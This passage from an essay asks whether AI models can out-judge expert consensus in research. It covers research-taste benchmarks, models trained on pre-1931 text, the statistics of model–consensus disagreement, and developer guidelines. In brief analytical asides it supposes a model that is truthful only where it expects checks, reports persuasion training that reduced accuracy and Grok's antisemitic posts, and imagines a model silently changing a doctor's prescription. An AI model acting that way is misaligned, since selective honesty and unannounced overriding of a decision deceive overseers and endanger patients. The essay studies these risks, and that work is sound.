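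The researchers agreed only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues counted only judgements the researchers were strongly confident about. The final 92 pairs also had to differ by at least two points in one researcher's scores. The 77% figure therefore describes people who had discussed the proposals, judging pairs chosen for being clear. It doesn't show that one researcher working alone would beat the best model on typical proposals.

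Could the models have scored badly because they were right and the researchers wrong? A rough calculation helps. Suppose each researcher has the same chance, a, of picking the better proposal, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If researchers agree with each other 77% of the time, *a* is about 87%. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match 87% of the labels, which is more often than the researchers match each other. For a perfect model to score only 60%, the researchers would have to lean towards the worse proposal on about 36% of the pairs. The data don't rule this out, because researchers also agree when they make the same mistake.

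The models' own behaviour makes it unlikely, though. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order in which a model saw two proposals, its stated preference moved by up to 25 percentage points. Models more sensitive to order also tended to score lower. The order has nothing to do with quality, so we can call the shift a fault without knowing which proposal is better.

Some of the disagreement arose because the models and the researchers judged by different standards. Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different research questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Models tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question in the prompt, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Removing that question raised the models' scores on these pairs by 17 points.

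In 17% of the cases where the researchers disagreed with each other, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and an experiment could show who was right. But in 21%, they valued importance, novelty and feasibility differently, or combined them differently, and such questions may have no correct answer.

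### Letting results decide

A test can avoid relying on expert opinion by scoring the results of following the model's advice. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and people eight open-ended AI research problems. A model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. A model that reached an expert's final score using half as much computing for experiments counted as twice as good. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as good as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

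TasteVal and TASTE tested different skills, so their seemingly opposite results need not conflict. TasteVal's problems were fixed in advance, while TASTE partly tested judgment about which problems were worth studying. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

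Testing a model against the future can still mean testing it against human opinion. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did far worse on specific approaches. The researchers' choices reflect what they thought was promising, so a model with a better idea that nobody pursued would score badly. Forecasts of events avoid this problem, because an election or a clinical trial has a result whatever people expected.

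Proofs are the clearest test, because even a sceptic can check one without trusting either the model or the majority. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. The case of the elliptic-curve seeds was nearly as clear, because Claude's answer was a procedure that other people could run.

### Models that stop in 1930

Researchers could test a model on beliefs that were overturned after its training text ends, and that text could end long before 2026. In 1930, for example, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. Researchers could ask a model trained only on text from before then whether continents move, and also ask it about beliefs from that time that have held up.

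According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to forget what happened after a date such as 1930 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Researchers have therefore started to train models from scratch on old text.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Some later text still got into the training data, so the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version had information about Roosevelt's presidency. This can happen when library records give the wrong date or when modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books.

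Those footnotes are a particular problem here because editors tend to add them where the original is mistaken. If talkie doubted a belief of 1930, it might have worked out the error itself or read the correction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model gives correct answers about events after its cutoff, later text has probably leaked into its training data. This test can detect knowledge of well-known events, but it could easily miss a single footnote about geology.

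Failure is hard to interpret too, because if talkie accepted a mistaken belief, we wouldn't know whether any model would have done so or only a small one trained on badly scanned books. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design on modern web text, and it did better than talkie on average, even after they allowed for questions that made no sense in 1930. Poor scanning is one likely reason. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people. Cleaning the text with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

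The published results mostly concern discoveries rather than doubts about the consensus. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Science and Technology Daily*'s *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) describes a similar test by Michael Hla, who used a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. It once produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and produced phrases that sounded like the physics of the time.

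A model can be more reliable than the consensus by doing much less than inventing relativity. It could usefully assign a belief held in 1900 only a 60% probability of being true, without offering an alternative. Levine and colleagues have measured how surprising later events are to talkie, and whether it can learn to write simple computer programs from examples, but they haven't reported whether it assigns lower probabilities to the beliefs that later proved false.

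An invented world would avoid both leaks and bad scans. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether they can find simple theories that explain them. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues did a version of this in July 2026, according to *Science and Technology Daily*. They gave a model several imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each. Researchers could also add a literature in which the world's inhabitants all accept a false theory, along with raw observations that contradict it. They could then vary the number of observations and how confidently the inhabitants wrote, and see at what point a model's answers matched the observations rather than the literature.

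### From settled disagreements to unsettled ones

Suppose that checks like these have settled many questions on which a model and the consensus disagreed. The model's record on those questions matters more than its overall accuracy. If a model is right with probability m on yes-or-no questions, the consensus is right with probability c, and their mistakes are independent, then the model's chance of being right when they disagree is:

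m(1 − c) / [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)c]

A model that is right 90% of the time is right in only 32% of its disagreements with a consensus that is right 95% of the time. If the consensus is right 70% of the time, the same model is right in 79% of their disagreements. A very good model that disagrees with the consensus should therefore usually be wrong in a well-tested field and right in a poorly tested one.

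Real mistakes aren't independent, so it is better to count how often the model was right in disagreements that have since been settled. If it was right in 14 of 20, its success rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, which includes 50%, the rate expected from chance. With 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. If the next disagreement resembles those 200, an observer who knows nothing else about it has good reason to think the model is more likely to be right.

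Most of the argument depends on that condition, which can fail in several ways. The settled cases might be disagreements with the general public, which a model can win by repeating what specialists wrote. Winning 200 of those is little evidence that the model would be right in a disagreement with the specialists. The cases may also have a common cause. If a model won 30 disputes about nutrition because the field relied on one faulty survey, those wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to 30.

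A company might publicise only the disagreements in which its model was right. To prevent this, somebody outside the company could record every disagreement, along with the probability the model gave, before anyone knows the answer. The model should also stay the same while the answers come in, which is inconvenient when developers replace models every few months.

The hardest failure to rule out concerns questions that nobody will ever check. People may share more mistakes on these questions, which would make a dissenting model more likely to be right than its track record suggests. But the model's reasoning has also been corrected less on them, which would make it less likely to be right. A model that could tell which questions somebody would eventually check might even be truthful only on those, and its excellent record would then be no evidence about its other answers. Friedl's theorem,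 that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest model, applies to track records too.

### Why persuasion is a poor test

The model's success in convincing people is evidence that it is right only if it persuades them of true claims more often than false ones. Suppose it convinces 60% of listeners when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. A listener who began undecided and was convinced should think the claim 60% likely to be true. If the model becomes so persuasive that it convinces 90% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, that listener should think the claim only 51% likely to be true.

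Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI was more persuasive than expert humans. An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), covered conversations about politics with nearly 77,000 people. It found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which is a reason not to treat persuasiveness as a sign of better judgement. A debate between equally persuasive opponents is safer than a monologue, but its safety still depends on what the judge can check.

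Persuasion could also spoil later comparisons. If a popular model convinces most experts, their agreement with it will look like independent confirmation. To avoid this, somebody would need to record what the experts thought before they consulted the model.

### What developers ask their models to do

Developers can't wait for these problems to be solved, because models already answer questions on which the evidence conflicts with official positions. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It says that seeking the truth may require disagreeing with experts. It is much more cautious about actions, and asks Claude to keep a very strong default toward conventional, expected behavior, even if its reasoning has led to an unusual conclusion.

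OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, makes an objective point of view the default. When there are several perspectives, a model should describe the significant ones fairly, with attention to the evidence and to reliable sources. In most cases the evidence and the sources support the same conclusion, but they conflict when the sources usually considered reliable are wrong.

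Elon Musk's company xAI says it wants its model Grok to be maximally truth-seeking. In 2025, its published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line in July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company mainly blamed other instructions, which had led Grok to mirror the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Whatever the exact cause, a model meant to be independent of mainstream opinion had repeated the opinions of another group.

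### Deference or independent judgement?

The case for deferring to the consensus starts with the fact that it is usually right in fields where people regularly test their beliefs. A model that disagrees is therefore probably mistaken, unless it has a better record than the field. Users often can't tell a well-founded objection from a confident error. A widely used model could also give the same bad advice to millions of people on the same day, whereas a doctor with an eccentric theory affects a few thousand patients. And a model that defers is hard to manipulate, because a user with a clever argument can't persuade it to abandon the consensus.

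Supporters of independent judgement can reply that a model that defers can never meet the third bar. If it always states the official view, it will never correct that view, however much evidence it has. It will also make the official view look better supported than it is, because its agreement is automatic and adds no independent opinion. Official positions do change, sometimes years after the evidence has. Governments can also contradict each other, so a model told to defer still has to decide whom to defer to.

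The arguments for deferring to the consensus are strongest when the user would have to take the model's word for it, as with an unexplained claim that a common drug is dangerous, and weakest when the model can supply a check, as with the elliptic-curve seeds. It makes sense to hold a model to different standards in these two cases, and to separate what it says from what it does. If a model tells a doctor that it gives the standard treatment only a 40% chance of being the best one, and explains which trial results led to that figure, somebody can examine the disagreement. A model that changed the prescription without telling the doctor would be relying on a track record that no current model has.

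Even the first kind of dissent is useful only if the 40% is reliable. If none of the model's past disagreements with the consensus in that branch of medicine have been settled, the doctor should treat the number as a reason to read the trials and keep prescribing the standard treatment in the meantime.
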